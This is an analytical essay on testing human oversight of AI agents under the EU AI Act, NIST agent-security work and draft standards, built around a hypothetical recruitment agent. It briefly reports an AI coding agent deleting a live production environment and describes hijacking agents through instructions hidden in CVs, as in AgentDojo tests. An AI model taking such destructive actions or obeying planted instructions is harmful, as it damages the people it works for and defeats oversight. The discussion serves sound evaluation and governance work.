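| Kind of document | Law and product requirements | Product specification; guidance | Management system requirements | Guidance | Guidance in preparation |
| Who must act | The provider; the employer under Article 26 | Nobody; advice for any organisation | Any organisation that wants the certificate | Nobody; advice for any organisation | Nobody, but federal agencies must use the control catalogue |
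| What must be shown | That the recruiter can oversee the agent effectively | That someone can take control (TS 8200) | That the organisation manages its AI properly | Nothing | Nothing yet; the likely subjects are identity, permissions and security |
| Are agents named? | Not in the article or the headings | Not in the titles or scope of 42105 | No | No | Yes |
| Is anything tested? | The agent, and perhaps the recruiter's automation bias | TS 8200 covers test approaches | The organisation, in an audit | Each organisation decides | Resistance to attack |
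| What follows from non-compliance? | Correction, withdrawal or a fine for breaching the Act | Nothing directly | No certificate, or loss of it | Nothing directly | Nothing directly for companies |

A company can lose a contract over NIST's agent standards even if they don't bind it directly. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early, before the standards begin to influence procurement requirements and supervisory action. A bank, for example, might refuse to buy an agent that has no identity of its own, even though no law requires one. Most of the industry wants NIST to go no further than voluntary guidance. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises the replies to the January request, names nine trade associations and similar groups that take this position. One of them, which represents app developers,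 added that NIST shouldn't assume every company has the computing capacity of the largest ones, since that would shut out small developers.

### Does a focus on security make oversight easier to test?

NIST's approach is easier to test than a general demand for effective oversight. Suppose the recruitment agent has its own account, with permission to read applications and write to the outbox. An assessor can log in with the agent's credentials and try to send an e-mail, delete an application or open the payroll records. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and repeating it next week will give the same result. The assessor doesn't need to know why the model behaves as it does or how alert the recruiter is. This is the kind of reproducible test that the Commission wants in harmonised standards.

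Separate identities also make other evidence more reliable. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned that an agent that uses a person's credentials can't be told apart from that person in any log. After an incident, investigators can't tell which of them acted. In the sample log of the recruitment agent, someone confirmed the rejection of application 217 after nine seconds. If the agent had used the recruiter's login, the entry might mean that the recruiter was careless or that the agent approved its own decision, so confirmation times would be poor evidence of how carefully the recruiter reviewed applications.

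NIST's identity project aims to prevent this. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine how logs can link an action to the agent that performed it and to the human authority that delegated the permission. An assessor could test these links by tracing 50 randomly chosen actions back to the agent and the human authority. The provider could go further and bar the agent's account from confirming rejections.

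Resistance to attack is measurable too. NIST tested agents running on a model from October 2024 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces developed at ETH Zurich. Researchers tried to hijack the agents as they worked with imitation tools in four settings, including office work and banking. The method still works with newer models. A provider could build a fifth setting with 500 invented job applications and hide instructions in some of the CVs. It would have to keep adding new attacks, because a good score only shows that the agent withstood the attacks in the test.

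These tests leave out most of what can go wrong for applicants. NIST's overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If the agent undervalues foreign degrees, all three are still intact, because no outsider has read the applications, nobody has tampered with the records, and the system is running normally. The agent also has permission to make each rejection. A reader commented below NIST's August post that permissions limit an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach.

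NIST's work addresses two of the four risk scenarios described earlier for this agent: the e-mail containing another applicant's data and the hidden instructions in a CV. It barely addresses the other two, the rejection of a qualified applicant and the gradual disadvantage to a group. The experiments on overseers suggest that people most need help with these last two, because nothing looks unusual.

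Security writers have made similar criticisms. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece of 3 December, Parnes (2026) objects that a NIST playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes writes for a security readership, so the victims are probably companies more than job applicants, but both can suffer from an agent they didn't choose and can't control.

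NIST's defenders can answer that the agency deals with effects on people in its general framework. ISO similarly covers them in separate guidance on impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), which helps organisations work out how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. The provider of the recruitment agent could use this guidance to identify people with foreign degrees or career breaks as groups at risk, and then use NIST's advice to limit what the agent can do.

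This answer is fair, but it is stronger on permissions than on effects. An assessor can test a permission in minutes, whereas the documents on effects mostly call for an organisation to consider and record them. A provider short of time will be tempted to focus on permission tests because they can produce a clear pass. Its file might then look thorough even if it contained 300 successful permission tests and only one page on discrimination.

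Some respondents wanted NIST to measure more than security. Google asked for benchmarks specific to agents. A submission from Princeton called for ways to evaluate reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed in 99.9% to 99.999% of cases. The recruitment agent falls short of that range, because it wrongly rejects ten of 500 applicants a day before anyone checks, a success rate of 98%. At 99.9%, it would wrongly reject one applicant every two days, and at 99.999%, one every 200 days.

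A reliability test would therefore catch errors that a security test does not cover. But, like a test of overseers, it needs an agreed right answer for each application. The provider would also need to report results by group as well as overall, because even at 99.9% reliability, all the applicants whom the agent wrongly rejects might have foreign degrees.

How far a provider can rely on NIST's controls depends on where the harm comes from. An IT agent is dangerous mainly when it does something it shouldn't be able to do, such as deleting a customer database. Narrow permissions and a separate identity reduce much of that danger and leave less for a person to watch for. A recruitment or credit agent can do great harm while staying within its permissions, because its job is to make decisions about people. Apart from critical infrastructure, most uses in Annex III are like this. Their providers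 should adopt NIST's controls, but they will still have to find out for themselves whether a recruiter or loan officer notices a wrong decision that the agent was allowed to make.

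## Whether checklist compliance fits multi-step agents

An assessor can judge whether a recruiter is able to oversee the agent by looking for the right features or by watching recruiters at work. Langer and colleagues place these methods at opposite ends of a scale. In the checklist approach, an auditor translates Article 14 into a list of features and procedures and checks that each exists. In empirical testing, researchers measure whether overseers notice and correct a system's errors. The work is a short position paper for a workshop and contains arguments but no experiment.

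### Two ways to test oversight

Langer and colleagues give three sample checklist items: someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, the overseer has had adequate training, and the system has a stop button. Auditors know this method from other software and can apply it quickly. But no list is complete, because one could always add an item, such as a maximum shift length, or make an existing item more specific. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

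Two of the three sample items concern a person who works for the deployer, so the provider of the recruitment agent can't check those items before the sale. The provider can only check that the training material exists, which is even weaker evidence that anyone will catch an error.

In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct decisions accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. These tests give the provider direct evidence of how well oversight works and show what to improve, but they take effort. Someone trained in psychology or in how people use computers has to plan and interpret the study, a result from one workplace may not hold in another, and reliable conclusions often need several studies. The provider also has to decide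 whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. That would miss the worst case, in which the recruitment agent clearly passes the checklist but recruiters let 40% of the flagged errors through. The agent could pass because it has a stop button, good training material and a notice about automation bias. It would be better to decide when to test based on the kind of risk. If preventing a harm depends on a person noticing something, the provider should test whether people notice it.

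### The argument against checklists

The argument that checklists don't suit agents has three premises:

1. Whether oversight is effective depends on the person, the system and the setting together.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the paths that an agent may take.
3. Errors build up over the steps of a run.

If these are true, the argument goes, a list of features can't establish that oversight is effective.

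There is good evidence that oversight depends on the person and the setting. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did. Langer and colleagues add that overseeing self-driving cars may require staying alert for hours, while overseeing hiring may require training in ethical reasoning.

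However, some parts of oversight don't depend on the person. If the stop command doesn't reach the mail server, even the most attentive recruiter can't stop the e-mails. A checklist can therefore prove that oversight is inadequate, since nobody can use a missing control, but meeting every item on it proves only that the controls exist.

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A provider might argue that supplying oversight features is enough, since Article 14(4) says only that overseers must be "enabled" to do certain things. But if competent recruiters with the planned training and workload regularly miss serious errors, it is hard to maintain that the agent enables them to oversee it, whatever its features.

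Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent that can use *k* tools over *n* steps has up to *k*^*n* possible paths. The recruitment agent's three tools allow 59,049 paths over ten steps and about 12 billion billion over 40. Most of them would make no sense, but even a tiny fraction is too many to test.

However, an assessor doesn't need to know every path an agent might take if all the paths end at a point that can be checked. If all rejections leave through one outbox, a check there works whatever route the agent took, so "No message leaves before the hold ends" is a good checklist item. Such a check can catch a message to the wrong address but not a poor ranking, because a wrongful rejection looks the same at the outbox as a justified one.

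Checklist compliance also fails if the agent can find and connect new tools during a run. Nannini and colleagues point out that the provider's assessment then covers a set of tools that the agent may no longer be using. The provider also can't have the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with a supplier the agent has only just chosen. The provider of a high-risk agent should therefore fix the set of tools before the assessment.

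*Regulating AI Agents* applies similar reasoning to kill switches, which shut a system down when certain events occur. Designers have to anticipate those events, but an agent in a new situation may cause harm in a way they did not foresee. The objection is sound for automatic shutdowns. A recruiter, however, can press stop for a reason that nobody listed, as long as they notice it.

### How errors build up

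Suppose each step of a run goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1% per step and 40 steps, this is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

To keep the chance of an error in a 40-step run below 5%, the provider would need a per-step error rate below 0.13%.

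Real errors are rarely independent. They may cluster, for example because an unusual CV confuses the agent at every step. With an error rate of 1% at each of 40 steps, the share of faulty runs could be anywhere from 1%, if the same runs go wrong at every step, to 40%, if no run contains more than one error. Only testing whole runs can show what share of a particular agent's runs are faulty.

An agent may notice an error and try again before it causes harm. But an error can make later steps wrong even if the agent makes no further mistakes. If the agent reads a foreign degree as "no degree", it can follow the employer's criteria perfectly and still reject a qualified engineer.

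Errors build up less in the recruitment agent's work than the length of its run suggests. The run has thousands of steps, but it is mostly made up of 500 short chains, one for each applicant, and a mistake about one applicant rarely affects the next. With eight steps per application and a 1% error rate per step, about 39 of the 500 applications would contain an error. The premise applies more strongly to an agent that assembles one person's credit file in 40 steps, each building on the last.

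The same arithmetic applies to oversight. A wrongful rejection is corrected only if the alert appears, the recruiter opens the case, the recruiter recognises the error, and the correction takes effect. If each of these four stages succeeds 90% of the time when the previous one has succeeded, only 66% of the errors are corrected. An auditor who examines each stage separately might still be satisfied with all four.

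The argument therefore holds for harms that a person has to notice, but it is much weaker for harms that a technical limit prevents whatever path the agent takes. A checklist backed by technical tests can be enough for those harms.

### What defenders of checklists can reply

Checklists cost less than trials with people, which would add to the already high cost of compliance. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy website, estimates that implementing the AI Act's harmonised standards will cost small and medium-sized companies about €200,000 a year or more. Checklists are also repeatable, because two auditors should agree on whether the agent has a stop button, and the provider can check again after each update.

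The other attraction of a checklist is legal certainty, because providers know what they have to do. Langer and colleagues fear that uncertainty may discourage small businesses from using AI at all. But they also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially if the company justifies it afterwards. A checklist provides certainty only if its requirements are precise. For example, "recruiters catch at least 90% of planted errors" is more precise than "the overseer has had adequate training", though it takes more work to test.

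Defenders can also object that a risk-based standard is more than a checklist, because the provider has to analyse its own system and choose measures to suit it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes such a standard. Since nobody can prescribe the right oversight measures for every system, the JRC wanted standards to specify how providers select, implement and test them. It expected the standards to include "verifiable outcomes" and criteria for testing whether the measures reduce risk, with people taking part in the tests where necessary.

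This addresses the problem of paths well, because the provider can adapt its measures to its own agent. But an auditor can still reduce a risk process to a checklist by confirming that the provider has identified scenarios, chosen measures and signed the file. The JRC's brief avoids this only because it also calls for tests of effectiveness. Without them, the provider of the recruitment agent could produce an impressive risk analysis that rests on an untested assumption about its recruiters.

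Product safety law has long relied on process requirements. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Act belongs to a framework of more than 70 EU laws on products from toys to pressure vessels. A maker of pressure vessels can follow a prescribed welding process because engineers know how welds affect a vessel's strength, and it can then pressure-test the finished vessel.

The comparison supports testing the finished product as well as process requirements, but it is weakest for agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that the method assumes a product's relevant properties can be determined when it goes on the market, whereas an agent's behaviour may change as it builds up a memory. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. If a product keeps changing, a good production process can't replace later tests.

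### Where the draft standard falls

DIN's published headings suggest that prEN 18229-3 mixes several kinds of requirement, but we can only infer what an assessor could check under each.

| Heading | What an assessor could probably check | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management integration (5.2) | Whether the provider identified scenarios, worked out the reaction timeframe and justified its measures | Process |
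| Measure categories and deployer measures (5.3, 5.4) | Whether the chosen measures have the required properties | Process and features |
| Awareness of automation bias (5.5.1) | Whether the overseer receives a warning | Feature |
| Testing for automation bias (5.5.2) | How much people over-rely on the system | Probably an outcome |
| Interpretation support and training material (5.6) | Whether they exist and cover the right subjects | Feature |
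| Intervention functions (5.7) | Whether the controls work | Technical test |
| Biometric identification (5.8) | Whether the system blocks unreviewed identifications; whether reviewers are competent | Technical test and process |
| Documentation (6) | Whether the instructions and technical file are complete | Documents |

On this evidence, the draft is a risk-based process standard with technical requirements for the controls. This is better than a checklist alone, and it suits agents reasonably well where a control, such as an outbox that holds messages, determines whether harm occurs. But only the heading of the automation bias clause suggests a test of people, and the only heading about competence concerns the people who review biometric identifications.

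No heading covers whether the overseer and the system together prevent harm. JTC 21 could add a criterion for this to clause 5.2.3, on selecting and documenting measures. For every risk scenario in which the provider relies on a person to catch problems, it would have to show in a trial that people catch a stated share of them. Without such a requirement in the final standard, a provider could satisfy most of the standard with good documents and working controls.

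### An outcome test for the recruitment agent

The provider of the recruitment agent could run such a trial before marketing, in four steps:

1. Two experienced recruiters independently judge archived applications, and the provider uses only those on which they agree.
2. The provider plants known errors at different points in realistic runs, such as a misread degree, a licence entered in the wrong field or two CVs mixed up.
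3. Other recruiters oversee the runs with the workload that the instructions for use describe, about 33 alerts a day of which about eight are real.
4. An error counts as caught only if the recruiter corrects it before the one-day hold ends. The provider also counts the justified rejections that recruiters overturn.

Without that last count, a recruiter could get a perfect score by overturning every flagged rejection.

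The provider also has to state which errors the catch rate refers to. The alert finds only 80% of wrongful rejections, so even a perfect recruiter who relies on it can't catch more than 80% of those planted in a run. If the recruiter catches 90% of the flagged ones, the combined rate is 72%. The provider needs the 90% figure to assess the recruiter's task and the 72% figure to assess what happens to applicants.

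A 90% pass mark is sensible for flagged errors. The alert misses two of the ten wrongful rejections a day and flags the other eight. A recruiter who catches 90% of those eight misses 0.8 on average, so 2.8 wrongful rejections a day get through, just within the provider's limit of three.

The number of errors to plant depends on how confident the provider wants to be. If the provider planted 29 errors, recruiters with a 90% catch rate would have only a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of catching them all. If the recruiters catch all 29, the provider can be 95% confident that their true catch rate exceeds 90%. To allow one miss, the provider needs to plant 46 errors, because recruiters with a 90% catch rate would have a 4.8% chance of missing at most one.

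| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance that recruiters with a true catch rate of 95% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |

Recruiters who catch 95% of errors are clearly above the threshold, but they would fail the shortest test about three times in four. A provider confident in its design may therefore prefer a longer test with 167 planted errors.

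The provider has to choose the number beforehand. If it plants 29, sees one miss and then extends the test to 46, recruiters with a true rate of 90% have two chances to pass, and their probability of passing rises from under 5% to about 7%. Extending the test again after each further miss can raise that probability more.

The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If one recruiter handles all 29 errors, the provider learns only about that recruiter. To learn about recruiters in general, the provider could observe 29 of them for a day each and count one randomly chosen error per person. Counting all eight of each person's errors would add less information than the larger total suggests, because a careless recruiter will probably miss several.

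Such a trial isn't prohibitively expensive. At an assumed €50 an hour, 29 recruiters working eight hours each would cost €11,600, or about 6% of €200,000, before the cost of preparing and analysing the study. A provider would notice the cost of repeating the trial four times a year, but it is hard to call that disproportionate for a product that handles more than 100,000 applications a year at each employer.

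### What can go wrong with the test

Recruiters who know they are being tested will probably look more carefully than usual. Anthropic avoided this by not telling its paid testers what it was measuring. An employer can't easily deceive its own staff for long, and it shouldn't, but it can tell them that planted errors may appear on any day, which gives them a reason to always stay alert. The planted applicants are invented, so nobody loses a job if a recruiter misses one, as long as the system removes them before it fills the interview slots.

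The choice of errors strongly affects the result. Suppose recruiters catch 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. They score 67.5% if the provider plants equal numbers of each, and 89.5% if nine out of ten are obvious. A provider could almost reach the pass mark just by changing the mix. It would be fairer to draw the errors from wrongful rejections that earlier reviews uncovered, and fairer still to have an outsider choose them. Even then, the test would contain only errors already discovered.

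A bias that emerges slowly is harder to plant. If an agent never invites applicants with career breaks, the pattern may stand out only after five days of results, so 29 separate trials would take 145 working days. The provider can shorten this by giving recruiters prepared summaries of five days' results, some with a hidden pattern and some without. This tests whether recruiters recognise the pattern, but not whether they would find time to look at the summary in an ordinary week.

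Deployers' conditions differ too, so a trial in which recruiters spend three minutes on each alert proves little about an employer that allows one minute. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use, so *Regulating AI Agents* goes too far in arguing that they aren't required to put in place the oversight measures that a provider specifies. But the paper is right that the Act is vague about how much deployers have to do. The provider should state the conditions of its trial in the instructions, including the workload and the recruiters' experience. An employer with different conditions would then know that the result doesn't apply to it, and could run a smaller trial of its own.

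Finally, the result applies only to the version the provider tested. To keep the result up to date, an employer could plant five errors a week in normal operation, which would give 30 results in six weeks. But if the model changes every month, those results will come from more than one version, so the provider needs a separate trial before each important change.

### Will the standards cover agents?

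A 2025 report on agents under the AI Act by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, concluded that the standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted by Nannini and colleagues). In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the draft report, Staes-Polet said it was based on a literature review and some interviews with experts. The conclusion is therefore a forecast, made before the draft standard on human oversight went to public enquiry.

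Two of its staff, Gardhouse and Oueslati, repeated the concern in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026). They called on the Commission to make sure that the standards committee addresses agents explicitly, and they put human oversight first among three priorities. They criticised Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling an agent also takes technical means such as automated logging and anomaly detection.

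That criticism is only partly fair. Article 14(3) allows a provider to build technical measures into the system, and Article 12 requires logs. A better oversight standard also wouldn't solve all the problems they describe. One of their examples is Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. Coding agents normally fall outside the high-risk class, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to Kiro however well JTC 21 wrote the standard. Their call to address agents explicitly is still well founded, but the headings of the draft published three months later don't show that the committee followed it.

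Nannini and colleagues, some of whom work on standards, offer the closest thing to a reply from the drafters. They say that a standard can cover agents without naming them, as the Act does, and that the standards bodies have publicly recognised that agents need special attention. But they concede that the drafts address agents "partially but not fully". They find that the standards deal substantively with hidden instructions and excessive permissions, two of five categories of threat in a survey of attacks on agents. They advise providers to write their own additional specifications for agents that delegate work to each other, carry a memory from one run to the next, or discover new tools.

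The two sides therefore agree that there is a gap, and disagree mainly about who should fill it. Nannini and colleagues argue that JTC 21 can't fill it now because researchers have hardly any validated methods for evaluating how agents behave, so there is little for a standard to adopt. This justifies leaving out detailed rules on groups of cooperating agents, but not a trial with planted errors, which needs no new science. Leaving the gap to providers also has a legal drawback, because a company's own specification gives no presumption of conformity.

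Their account is based on working documents from January 2026, when human oversight was still part of the combined draft. JTC 21 may have added material on agents since then.

### Evidence for each action

In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara wants the recorded decision on each consequential action to include the reason for it. He adds three technical requirements:

- Each risk score comes with a range. A score of 0.4 that could plausibly lie between 0.35 and 0.45 calls for a different response from one that could lie between 0.15 and 0.85.
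- Nobody can alter the log unnoticed. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.
- The scoring adjusts as the agent, its tools and its users change.

In the discussion below the post, Wehrung objected that constantly checking every action could make agents less useful, and that banks don't review every keystroke of their employees. Sirkkavaara answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and pass only a small share to people. Sirkkavaara's comparison is the better one because the recruitment agent already works this way. Software checks 500 applications, and a recruiter sees about 33.

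Wehrung also warned that the supervising software might be as opaque as the agent. Sirkkavaara's program, Vaara, is open source, so others can inspect how it reaches its decisions. An employer that buys a closed product would have to trust its supplier about how it works.

Sirkkavaara cautions that such records are evidence but do not settle whether a company complies. Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that companies can demonstrate compliance with Articles 12 to 14 only through action-level records of how people exercised their authority. Such records seem indispensable for agents whose individual actions can do serious harm, but requiring them as a general rule is too strict. In the recruitment example, 467 rejections a day go out without any human decision, so the records can show only that nobody intervened. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good the alert is.

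The records also cannot replace an outcome test, since a log can be complete even when the overseer has missed an error, but they can make a trial more useful. The provider can use them to find realistic errors for the trial, check that employers work under the trial's conditions, and see when the agent's behaviour differs so much from the tested version that it needs a new trial.

The proposal to keep adjusting the scoring is the riskiest part of the scheme for recruitment. Banks usually learn which payments were fraudulent because customers complain, but employers rarely learn which rejections were wrong, so the software may have only the recruiter's decisions to learn from. If recruiters confirm 40% of the wrongful rejections they see, the software will treat those confirmations as correct answers and gradually stop raising alerts for the errors recruiters overlook. To prevent this, the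 provider should adjust the alert using cases where it knows the right answer, including the planted ones.
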